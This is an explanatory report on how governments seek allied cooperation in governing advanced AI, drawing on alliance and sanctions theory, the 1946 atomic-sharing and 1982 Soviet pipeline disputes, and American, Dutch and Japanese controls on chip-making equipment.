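# Allied coalitions in national strategies for governing advanced AI

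## Why governing advanced AI depends on other countries

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, agreements and technical controls that governments use to try to steer how companies build and use the most capable AI systems. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training these models and running them for customers takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. No country makes everything this requires. An American company may design a chip, a Taiwanese company manufacture it on Dutch and Japanese machines, and a South Korean company supply the memory, before it goes into a data centre in the Gulf. A government that hopes to control frontier AI must therefore consider what other governments will do, including friendly ones with their own interests.

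### What partners can add or withhold

Such a government may want to control who gets the inputs to AI and who may use the strongest models, set safety rules for developers, and enforce an agreement to limit development. These aims require different kinds of help from other countries.

Governments usually restrict inputs through export controls, which are legal rules requiring permission to send a good, software or know-how to foreign users. If only one of several suppliers applies such a rule, the buyer turns to the others, so the main way a partner can help is by also refusing to sell. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, lists American weaknesses that allied industry could cover, including chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds an AI processor), critical minerals and open-source models. Partners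 can also help detect smuggling through their territory. Chips are small and easy to resell, and customs officers in a transit country may notice a diversion that the exporting government cannot see.

A developer's home government can order it to cut off foreigners' access to a finished model without asking anyone abroad, because the developer usually keeps the model on servers it controls and customers reach it over the internet. Foreign partners' leverage is mostly their market, since their companies and ministries pay for AI services and can take that money elsewhere. Scott and Pan describe governments using public procurement to favour domestic firms and restricting where data may go, in part because they fear an American "kill switch" that could be used to force a diplomatic concession. The goal of such measures is often called sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure or models that a state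 controls itself so that no foreign government can switch them off. As of early 2026, Scott and Pan still considered a real move away from American infrastructure more a risk than a reality.

A partner with a large market can apply its safety rules to developers based elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they have their headquarters. Expertise also matters, because a country that is good at testing AI models can choose whether to share its results. Several countries have set up safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Partners can also add legitimacy, though this is harder to measure. Foreign governments may suspect that a safety standard written by one country protects that country's companies. They have less reason to suspect one they helped to write, which is why Scott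 and Pan want American officials to draft standards jointly with allies and take them to international bodies.

An agreement to limit AI development would need several kinds of help from other countries. Suppose two leading countries agreed to cap the size of training runs, perhaps because they feared superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. A company that wanted to exceed the cap could look for a third country with enough chips and electricity. The cap would hold only if the governments of possible host countries refused to allow larger runs, and if someone could check that none took place. Partner countries could help with checking by opening their data centres to inspectors and sharing manufacturers' records of where chips went. But they could also refuse to follow a limit they had no part in setting.

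Which partners a country needs depends on its aim. Around 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, matched proposed American initiatives with the countries best suited to each. It chose Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands for exploiting hardware chokepoints (steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off). It chose Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Japan for shaping global norms and standards, and the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Japan for coordinating the screening of foreign investment. Only Japan appears on all three lists. The lists are old and reflect what American analysts thought useful to the United States, but they give good reason to doubt claims that treat "the allies" as a single body.

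### Allies and coalition partners

Half of the countries on CSET's hardware list are not American allies in the strict sense. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has never had one with Israel or Singapore. In ordinary political speech, "ally" can mean any friendly government. *Who is an ally and why does it matter* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, reserves the word for a state that another has promised by treaty to defend, or one that it fights alongside in a war. In this stricter sense, an alliance is a lasting formal commitment between states that usually includes mutual defence. A coalition is a group of states working together for a particular aim, whether or not they are allies.

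A country can join an AI coalition without being a treaty ally of its leader. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, but has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States. Either side can therefore leave the arrangement without breaking a promise to fight for the other. The Emirates stays because continued access to advanced chips and American business is worth more to it than what the coalition asks in return. If the terms worsen, a country in this position has considerable room to hedge by keeping ties with two rival powers so that it doesn't depend on either. A treaty ally such as Japan has less room, because the government that asks it to restrict exports also guarantees its defence.

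Defense Priorities warns that "quasi-allies", which have a looser relationship with the United States, may wrongly believe that they have American military protection. They may then neglect their own defences or provoke their neighbours, and so pull the United States into trouble outside its core interests. Something similar could happen in an AI coalition if members mistake a promise about chips for a promise of military protection.

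### The fears of being deserted and dragged in

Allies remain unsure of each other even after signing a treaty. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) based his account of alliances on two fears, abandonment and entrapment, terms he credited to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment happens when an ally deserts a state, for example by failing to honour its obligation. Entrapment happens when a state is dragged into an ally's quarrel over interests it does not share, or shares only in part.

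The remedy for one fear aggravates the other. A state that backs its ally firmly has less cause to worry about losing it, but the ally may grow more intransigent. Holding back can restrain the ally, but it also makes the ally wonder whether to look elsewhere. Adversaries watch each of these moves too. Snyder's example is Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in the years before 1914. Grey understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he could do little about it because he feared that both partners would desert him if he tried to ease the pressure on Germany.

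Which ally gives way depends on how much each needs the other. Snyder separated direct dependence, the need for a partner's military help, from indirect dependence, a strategic interest in keeping the partner out of an adversary's control. NATO's European members depended directly on the United States, which depended on them indirectly, to contain Soviet power. Snyder also observed that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over its opponent. A government cannot easily have both, which has some bearing on technology policy. He thought allies' anxieties were milder in a world of two superpowers, where the allies had few alternative partners and the superpower would defend them for its own reasons. He gave this as a major reason why NATO's members kept quarrelling, since they could do so with little fear for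 the alliance.

Snyder was writing about war, so his terms need some stretching to fit disputes over AI, which mostly concern trade and access. Abandonment here means losing chips or models that a country's hospitals, companies or armed forces have come to rely on, and entrapment means losing sales or facing Chinese retaliation in a contest that the leading country chose. The fear of a "kill switch" that Scott and Pan report is a fear of abandonment in this wider sense. That fear seems to have grown. When CSET surveyed officials from more than a dozen American allies and partners around 2020, 80 percent said that their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Six years later, Scott and Pan found allies sceptical of American intentions, though this is the judgement of two analysts, and they give no figure to compare with the survey's.

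In much of the literature, the stronger ally fears entrapment and the weaker one fears abandonment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that a weak ally may fear both, because it has little control over what its protector does but still suffers the consequences. Their example is Japan in the late 1950s, which feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union and China. A country whose factory or data centre makes it useful in an American contest with China is in a similar position.

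Analysts disagree about how often allies drag strong states into wars. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States went to war for a partner that an American commitment had emboldened to behave aggressively. It does find a weaker effect, which it calls entanglement, in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, where American leaders worried about their reputation for keeping promises or came to treat a partner's interests as their own. A commentary in War on the Rocks uses the stronger term for a recent American entry into war, citing Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that the government knew Israel was about to strike and that an attack on American forces would follow. His statement shows that an ally's decision set the timing, but not that American backing had emboldened Israel, which RAND's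 definition also requires. In AI coalitions, the weaker partner's fear looks better founded than the stronger partner's, because the leading country usually starts the restrictions.

### Deals that have to pass at home

Snyder's model treats each state as a single actor, and he says in a footnote that he left out domestic politics deliberately. But a minister who promises an ally to stop selling a machine needs the support of parliament, other ministries and perhaps the company that makes it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes such bargaining as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators for two governments seek a tentative agreement, and at Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam calls this second step ratification, which he defines broadly enough to include both a Senate vote and labour unions' willingness to cooperate with an austerity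 plan.

The central idea is the win-set, the set of international agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two sides can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

In a hypothetical negotiation, a leading country asks a partner to cut its sales of a chipmaking tool to a rival, and the two bargain over the size of the cut. The leading country's legislature will accept any cut of 40 percent or more, and the partner's parliament will accept any cut up to 60 percent. Any cut from 40 to 60 percent could therefore pass in both countries, and negotiators who split the difference would settle on 50.

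Now suppose that a party close to the tool industry joins the partner's government, and parliament's limit drops to 45 percent. The overlap shrinks to between 40 and 45 percent, with a midpoint of 42.5. This constraint helps the partner, because its negotiator can truthfully say "I could never get it accepted at home", and the other side must settle for less. But if the limit drops again, to 35, no deal would pass both legislatures, and the talks fail even if both negotiators want one.

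| Largest cut the partner's parliament accepts | Deals that both sides can ratify | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 40 to 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 45 percent | 40 to 45 percent | 42.5 percent |
| 35 percent | none | no deal |

The leading country has two ways out of the deadlock. It can improve the package, say with investment in the partner's chip industry, so that some members of parliament who dislike the cut vote for it anyway. If this raises the limit to 50, a deal is possible again. Putnam used the term synergistic linkage for an international bargain that creates an option domestic politics alone could not. The leading country can also threaten to make the consequences of refusal worse. Constituents compare a proposed agreement with no agreement, and in Putnam's account the win-set grows as the consequences of having no agreement worsen. Unlike an offer, though, a public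 threat can shrink the win-set by making the issue politically charged. Putnam observed that this often brings in groups who worry less about the consequences of failure.

Foreign pressure works best when someone inside the country already wants what the foreigners are asking for. Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax relief worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each government, a faction had favoured the policy for its own reasons but had been losing the argument. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and let others push him. A divided partner may therefore be easier to persuade than a united one.

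Ratification also makes it harder for states to trust each other's promises. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a state breaks its word because it sees an advantage in doing so, from involuntary defection, in which its leaders cannot deliver what they promised. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. The United States is a difficult partner in this respect because 34 of its 100 senators can block a treaty. The risk of Senate rejection strengthens American negotiators' bargaining position, but it also makes their counterparts warier of American promises.

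### Chokepoints and rules that reach abroad

In the example above, either side could say no, but a government that controls something everyone else needs may not have to ask for agreement. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how some governments came to be in that position. As an international network grows, newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, because that is cheaper and more useful. Over time, most traffic runs through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, not statecraft, and most of them are in rich industrial countries, above all the United States.

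Farrell and Newman identify two powers that a state gains from authority over a hub. The panopticon effect, which they name after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a single guard could watch the inmates, lets the state observe what passes through the hub. The chokepoint effect lets the state cut others off from the hub. To use either power, the state needs both a hub within its borders and domestic laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman found that the American government could collect huge amounts of internet data even over allied objections, but had no comparable legal means of making American internet companies cut foreigners off. When the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

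Farrell and Newman's best evidence is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels and kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which exposed it to both European and American law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its data to trace terrorist money. In February 2012 a Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme itself, banned SWIFT from serving those banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman judge that the EU would probably not have acted without that pressure, and that the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition.

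In May 2018, President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. This time the EU objected, but SWIFT still cut off key Iranian institutions. Allied consent had mattered less than the 2012 episode suggested, at least for the immediate result.

Many of the 2018 sanctions were extraterritorial rules, which are national rules that bind foreign companies abroad. Such a rule relies on a link between the foreign company and the country that makes the rule, such as a payment that passes through an American bank, or American software, components or machinery in the company's factory. The government forbids anyone with that link from making certain deals, even if buyer and seller are both foreign and the goods never enter its territory. The penalty is often the loss of the link. A European manufacturer that sells to Iran, for instance, may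 lose access to the American financial system. Faced with a choice between its Iranian business and its dollar business, it usually gives up the Iranian business, even if its own government opposes the policy. An export control on chips can work in the same way, by requiring an American licence for a chip that a foreign factory makes with American tools and sells to a third country.

A government that acts unilaterally, without the agreement of the partners its measure affects, can move quickly because it skips the bargaining that Putnam describes. The drawback is that those partners may later try to depend on it less. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained in 2018 that the United States was not "the economic policeman of the planet", and Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, began to discuss separate European payment channels. Farrell and Newman doubted that Europe could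 build them soon, but argued more broadly that states stay in a network only while staying is less of a burden than leaving. They also argued that America's allies, more than its rivals, either control important hubs or could credibly set up alternatives. The Chinese government, too, appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States first moved to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers.

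The theory has limits as a guide to AI. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and internet traffic, and mentioned manufacturing supply chains only as a likely extension. They also noted that goods with many interchangeable suppliers, such as oil, have no single point of control. Analysts have to judge separately whether each part of the AI industry is more like SWIFT or more like oil.

### Four questions for each case

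Three claims recur in arguments about AI strategy. The first is that allied support adds to a country's influence, as CSET argued in its case for an "alliance-centric strategy". The second is that unilateral action damages alliances, as Farrell and Newman warn. The third, which follows from Snyder and Putnam, is that coalition politics narrow a government's choice of strategy, because a policy that suits its own interests may frighten an ally or fail in a foreign parliament. Testing any of these claims against a real dispute, whether over atomic secrets in 1946 or AI models in 2026, means answering the same four questions.

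1. What did the leading country want? Its public reasons may differ from its working aims, and it may have wanted more than one of the four kinds of control.
2. What could its partners withhold? The answer may be supply, a market, territory, expertise or legitimacy, and it matters whether the leading country could replace what it lost.
3. What were they offered or threatened with? Money, technology and military protection can widen the set of acceptable deals, and an extraterritorial rule can make refusal pointless.
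4. What did they do? Protests are cheap, and many partners complain and comply. The better evidence is in licences refused, contracts moved, laws passed and alternatives built, some of which take years to appear.

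## Two earlier disputes among allies: atomic secrets in 1946 and the Soviet pipeline in 1982

In 1946 Congress barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. Britain went on to build its own bomb. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told their companies to ignore him. Both disputes ended in a settlement, so each side's gains and losses are easier to judge than in most current disputes over AI.

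### The end of atomic sharing

Britain began work on an atomic bomb before the United States did. In March 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, calculated that as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235 could explode with the power of thousands of tons of dynamite. The British project that followed helped persuade the United States to start the Manhattan Project in 1942. The American project soon became much larger than the British one, and by 1943 Britain needed access to it more than the Americans needed British help.

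On August 19, 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and each needed the other's consent before using it on anyone else or passing information to a third country. Churchill also gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial and industrial uses of atomic energy after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

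Congress had not approved these promises, and most of its members did not know about them. Roosevelt died in April 1945. A year later his successor, Harry Truman, told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the United States had no duty to help Britain build an atomic plant. On August 1, 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually known as the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included the British physicist Alan Nunn May had made Congress more determined not to share them. In Putnam's terms this was partly involuntary defection, since the law barred Truman from keeping the promises, but he had begun to back out before it passed.

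Britain had uranium ore that it could withhold from the United States. The two governments shared the ore they bought, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and Britain had built up a stockpile while American plants needed more. In January 1948 Britain let the United States take the Congo's output for two years and gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. In return it received technical information, but none on how to make weapons.

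### Whether exclusion caused the British bomb

The dates seem to support the claim that the McMahon Act drove Britain to build a bomb. The act took effect on January 1, 1947, and one week later a small group of British ministers decided to develop the weapon. At their meeting, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Ministers also feared that the United States might abandon Britain by returning to isolationism, and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power.

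But the British government had started preparing much earlier. On August 10, 1945, four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Attlee convened a secret committee on nuclear policy, which he nicknamed the "Atom Bomb Committee". By the end of that year, more than seven months before Truman signed the act, the committee had approved a reactor to produce plutonium. A reactor could serve research as well as weapons, so this was not yet a decision to build a bomb, but it does show that ministers wanted the means to make one while they still hoped for American help.

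Britain kept its bomb programme after the United States resumed sharing, and used American help to improve it. If exclusion had been the main reason for the programme, ministers might have given it up once they had access to American weapons. Most likely, London wanted its own bomb anyway, and exclusion made the project slower, more expensive and more separate from the American one. A jointly run programme might have left Britain less independent, but nobody can know whether ministers would have accepted that.

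Britain tested its first atomic bomb on October 3, 1952, in the Montebello Islands off Western Australia, and became the third nuclear power. British leaders hoped the test would persuade Washington to restore the partnership, but a month later the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device. Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. The United States then agreed to supply bombs for the Royal Air Force to carry, but it kept custody of them and was not yet willing to share its designs.

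The British Cabinet had approved work on a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and a British test succeeded in November 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the month before, which made Washington keener to work with its allies on science. Congress loosened the law in 1958, and on July 3 the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, called "the Great Prize". The agreement let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

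The amended law reserved the fullest sharing for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Britain qualified, but France did not. An American policy meant to limit the number of countries with the bomb therefore ended up rewarding Britain for building one anyway.

The atomic dispute did little damage to the wider alliance. The United States and Britain helped found NATO in 1949, while the dispute was still going on. Britain resented American policy but stayed, as Snyder's account would predict, because it had no other partner that could protect it from the Soviet Union. The harm to the United States is harder to measure. The country lost twelve years of close work with capable British scientists, but it still built a thermonuclear device first.

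### The Soviet gas pipeline

By 1981 several West European companies had agreed to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The compressors that push the gas along run on turbines, and the European companies used a turbine design from the American company General Electric. On December 13, 1981, Poland's communist government declared martial law. Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to it from December 30. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping the patented rotors, the spinning cores of the turbines (Congressional Research Service, 1982). France and West Germany reaffirmed their support for the pipeline anyway.

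Poland was the public reason for the sanctions. The Reagan administration also disliked the pipeline itself, because gas sales would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency and make Western Europe more dependent on Soviet energy. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made the equipment under American licences. This extraterritorial rule applied even to contracts that companies had already signed.

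AEG-Telefunken, the parent of the German turbine maker AEG-Kanis, was in financial trouble, and according to another Congressional Research Service (1982) report, it might go bankrupt without a $265 million Soviet contract. According to the same report, the French company Alsthom was the only one of General Electric's European licensees with the facilities to make the rotors. If France let Alsthom go ahead, the company could supply the rotors that Washington was withholding.

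France ordered its companies to deliver despite the American embargo. In Britain, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies from complying with it: John Brown Engineering, Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom) and AAF. He called the American measure "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). Another peer said about 3,000 British jobs were at stake. John Brown's works were in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20 percent.

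Italy's government was more divided. When the foreign minister, Emilio Colombo, announced in July that Italy would honour its signed contracts, the leader of the Social Democratic Party attacked him for acting without consultation, according to the cable *Italy and the Siberian Gas Pipeline* (US Embassy Rome, 1982). West Germany responded more quietly. Its government approved of the French action and said it could not stop its own company from delivering, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*.

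The US Commerce Department responded by cutting companies off from American goods and technology. It started in August with Dresser France, a Texas company's subsidiary, which the French government had legally compelled to ship compressors. The department soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment.

| Country | What the government did | Companies penalised included |
|---|---|---|
| France | Ordered companies to deliver | Dresser France, Creusot-Loire |
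| United Kingdom | Forbade four companies to obey the embargo | John Brown |
| Italy | Said it would honour signed contracts | Nuovo Pignone |
| West Germany | Said it could not stop deliveries | AEG-Kanis |

Two governments could each punish Dresser France for obeying the other. In September, a Dutch court put another American subsidiary in a similar position by ordering it to deliver seismic equipment for the Soviet Union despite the ban.

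The Europeans also thought the policy unfair. Reagan had ended an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and Cockfield complained that Americans kept shipping large quantities of grain while their allies suffered most from the pipeline sanctions. The two sides were already quarrelling over steel. Even so, Cockfield stressed the importance of the Western alliance and said he had limited his directions to four companies to avoid escalating the dispute.

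NATO's foreign ministers discussed the problem in Canada in October. Hansard's *Siberian pipeline project* (1982) records a British minister telling Parliament that they were united on the need to settle it quickly. Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13. He announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, would strengthen controls on strategic exports, and would work towards a common policy on export credits, the state-backed loans that helped the Soviet Union buy Western goods. France promptly denied being party to any such agreement.

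Washington had therefore given up sanctions that were not stopping the pipeline in return for promises about future trade. These promises had some value, since the allies later tightened export controls and discussed limits on their dependence on Soviet gas. But the allies had been discussing credits and strategic exports before June, so it is hard to say how much the sanctions added. Soviet gas began to reach Western Europe through the new pipeline in 1984.

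This outcome differs from the 2018 dispute over Iran, when SWIFT cut off Iranian banks despite European objections. In 1982 the equipment and much of the know-how were already in European factories, and European governments were willing to use the law to compel their own companies. The CIA thought the most likely next step was for Alsthom to make 40 rotors under its existing Soviet contract. The United States could hurt these companies by threatening to cut off future supplies, but it could not take back what they had already learned.

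The dispute did not break the alliance either. Britain, Italy and West Germany began to receive new American nuclear missiles in late 1983, despite large protests. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2019) points out that the United States and Europe have often disagreed about sanctions, and suggests that the relative harmony before Donald Trump's presidency may have been the exception.

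### Whether sanctions work better with partners

The pipeline dispute is only one case, famous partly because it went badly. Political scientists have compared hundreds of others to find out whether a country gets more from sanctions when its partners join in.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) tested this with sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990, and its main analysis covered 110 of them. The leading country received no cooperation from others in 61 cases and significant cooperation in only 10. Partners did increase the economic damage, raising the average cost to the target from about 1 percent of national output with no cooperation to 3.6 percent with significant cooperation.

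The extra damage did not bring larger concessions. Drezner scored each concession from 0 (none) to 4 (full acceptance of a major demand). He then used a regression to estimate how cooperation affected the score, controlling for factors such as the target's losses and its earlier relations with the leading country. He also recorded whether an international organisation had called for or approved the sanctions. The table combines his estimates to compare each type of coalition with a country acting alone and without an organisation's support. A higher figure means larger concessions are more likely.

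| Cooperation from other countries | No organisation's support | With an organisation's support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

Loose coalitions did worse the larger they were, and this effect was statistically significant. When an organisation supported the sanctions, larger coalitions did better, though even a large one did only somewhat better than a country acting alone. That last comparison is the least certain, because organisations had supported sanctions in only 24 cases.

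Holding the target's losses constant leaves out one of the main ways partners help, which is by increasing those losses. Drezner's separate estimates suggest that each step up in cooperation cost the target about 0.7 percent of national output, and that higher costs led to larger concessions. Including this effect offsets roughly a quarter of the harm from a loose coalition, so his main finding still holds.

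Drezner argued that governments join a coalition and then drift away, which encourages the target to wait. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, and other exporters promised not to exploit the shortfall. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina abandoned the effort. Australia and Canada later increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain in 1980. Drezner concluded that a small coalition that holds together is better than a large one that breaks apart easily.

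A simple model shows why an organisation might help. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek, 2019) treats two sanctioning countries as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A country that imposes sanctions loses *c* and gives its partner a larger benefit, *b*. When both impose sanctions, each gains *b* − *c*. A country that keeps trading while its partner imposes sanctions gains *b*, so it does better by cheating if the two never deal with each other again.

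Now suppose that after each round they meet again with probability *w*, and that a country that cheats loses its partner's cooperation for good. Cheating brings *b* once. Continued cooperation brings an expected total of (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*), which is at least as much when *w* ≥ *c*/*b*. If sanctions cost 4 and bring a benefit of 10, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 40 percent. Regular meetings in an organisation make another round more likely. Walentek found that a record of keeping to past sanctions and years of shared membership in an organisation both helped predict joint sanctions.

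Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan reached a more favourable conclusion about partners than Drezner had nine years earlier. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009), they used a newer collection of 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. They also found that this result depended on the number of issues at stake and the involvement of an international institution. Coalition members with one demand can agree on what would satisfy it, but those with several may disagree about which concessions are enough unless an institution holds them to a common position. As Walentek notes, Bapat and Morgan had few cases of coalitions with several demands, which makes this part of the finding less secure.

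The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) explains that the newer collection includes threats because a target may give in before sanctions begin. Governments imposed sanctions in 527 of the original 888 cases. The collection also includes ordinary trade disputes, which made up 48 percent of the 1,412 cases in its expanded version. A threat to raise tariffs over beef tests a coalition differently than an attempt to end a war does. Walentek reports that multilateral sanctions still succeeded more often than unilateral ones in the expanded collection, although most sanctions of either kind failed.

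The results also depend on the period. Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, published counts of American successes and failures from an updated version of the collection Drezner used. Subtracting the unilateral cases from the American total gives the record with partners.

| Period | United States alone | United States with partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1969 | 10 of 19 succeeded (53 percent) | 7 of 17 succeeded (41 percent) |
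| 1970–2014 | 11 of 54 succeeded (20 percent) | 25 of 57 succeeded (44 percent) |

Before 1970 the United States did slightly better alone, though on very few cases. After 1970 it succeeded more than twice as often with partners. Drezner's data included the earlier decades, unlike Bapat and Morgan's. One possible reason for the change is that targets had fewer alternatives just after the Second World War, when the United States supplied a larger share of the world's goods and money. These are raw counts, however, and governments may choose to act alone in different kinds of disputes from those in which they act with partners.

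The studies agree most about institutions. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested which findings held up when the analysis changed, and found that the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target consistently mattered. But *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review that draws on 1,547 sanctions cases, stresses that even substantial economic damage often fails to change a government's policy.

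All of this research measures whether a target gave in to a demand. Many technology controls aim instead to keep a rival from acquiring a capability, or at least to delay it, and they can succeed even if the rival concedes nothing. For such controls, Drezner's finding that partners raised the target's costs may be more relevant than his finding about concessions. His account of the grain embargo still applies, because one supplier that changes its mind can undo a denial policy even faster than it can weaken a demand.

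### When companies own the technology

The atomic case is a poor guide to how governments can control privately developed AI. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project, owned its plants and could classify its results. Britain's government could build a rival programme with public money and keep it secret. Most frontier AI developers, however, are companies with foreign customers, investors and staff. A government that cuts allies off from these companies' work also reduces the revenue of companies it may be relying on to stay ahead, and the companies can lobby against the policy.

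The pipeline dispute is the closer parallel to AI, because companies owned the technology and moved it between countries through licences and sales. It suggests that practical control lies with whichever government can stop the next delivery, which is not always the company's home government. A European government could order a local factory to ship a compressor that was already built, but it could not do the same with an AI model that an American developer keeps on its own servers. A model whose trained parameters are already on a local computer is more like the compressor, since a later ban cannot easily remove it.

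Private competition also changes what an excluded ally can do. Britain could not buy a bomb from another country, and took more than five years from its formal decision to its first test. When US restrictions held up pipe-laying machines from the American company Caterpillar, the Soviet Union bought them from the Japanese company Komatsu instead. An ally that loses access to one AI company's model may likewise turn to another supplier, if the alternative is good enough and the supplier's government allows the sale. Neither case shows how good an alternative must be when the technology improves within months and the best version may matter far more than the second best.

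## Chip-making equipment: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from making the most advanced chips, especially those used for AI. American companies make many of the machines chip factories need, but the most important one comes from the Netherlands and several others come from Japan. Washington therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies, and each did part of what Washington asked. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would impose much of the rest.

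### Who makes what

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material. The projecting step, called lithography, largely determines how small a chip's features can be. Smaller features let a chip do more computing with the same electricity.

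The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A fab can print finer patterns than an immersion machine normally allows by printing one layer in several passes (multi-patterning), but the extra passes take time and ruin more chips.

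The shares below are rough estimates for about 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia and other American companies | Most of the market outside China |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all, with SK Hynix above half |
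| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon (Japan) | Nearly all, mostly ASML |
| Coating and developing wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90 percent |
| Deposition, etching and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Most of the market, split by type of tool |

Christian Chung, a former American intelligence officer, argues in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States and its partners together control virtually every critical point in this chain. None of them does so alone. EUV lithography is the nearest thing in the AI industry to SWIFT, because only ASML sells EUV machines. Etching and deposition tools are easier to replace, because companies in more than one country make them.

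The United States also has leverage over ASML itself because the company's machines contain American parts, including light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

### What one supplier can achieve alone

A hypothetical example shows why Washington wanted partners. Three suppliers, each in a different country, sell interchangeable machines and hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market. Each can raise its sales by half if a competitor leaves.

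| Who stops selling | What the buyer can still get |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 percent |
| The first supplier | 45 + 30 = 75 percent |
| The first and second | 30 percent |
| All three | Nothing |

When the first country stops selling, its company loses 50 units of sales, or half the market, but the buyer loses only a quarter of its supply because the other two companies sell 15 and 10 units more. If the second country then stops selling, the buyer loses another 45 percentage points of its supply, and the third country's exit removes the last 30. Three-quarters of the damage therefore comes from the two smaller suppliers, who also have the most to gain by staying.

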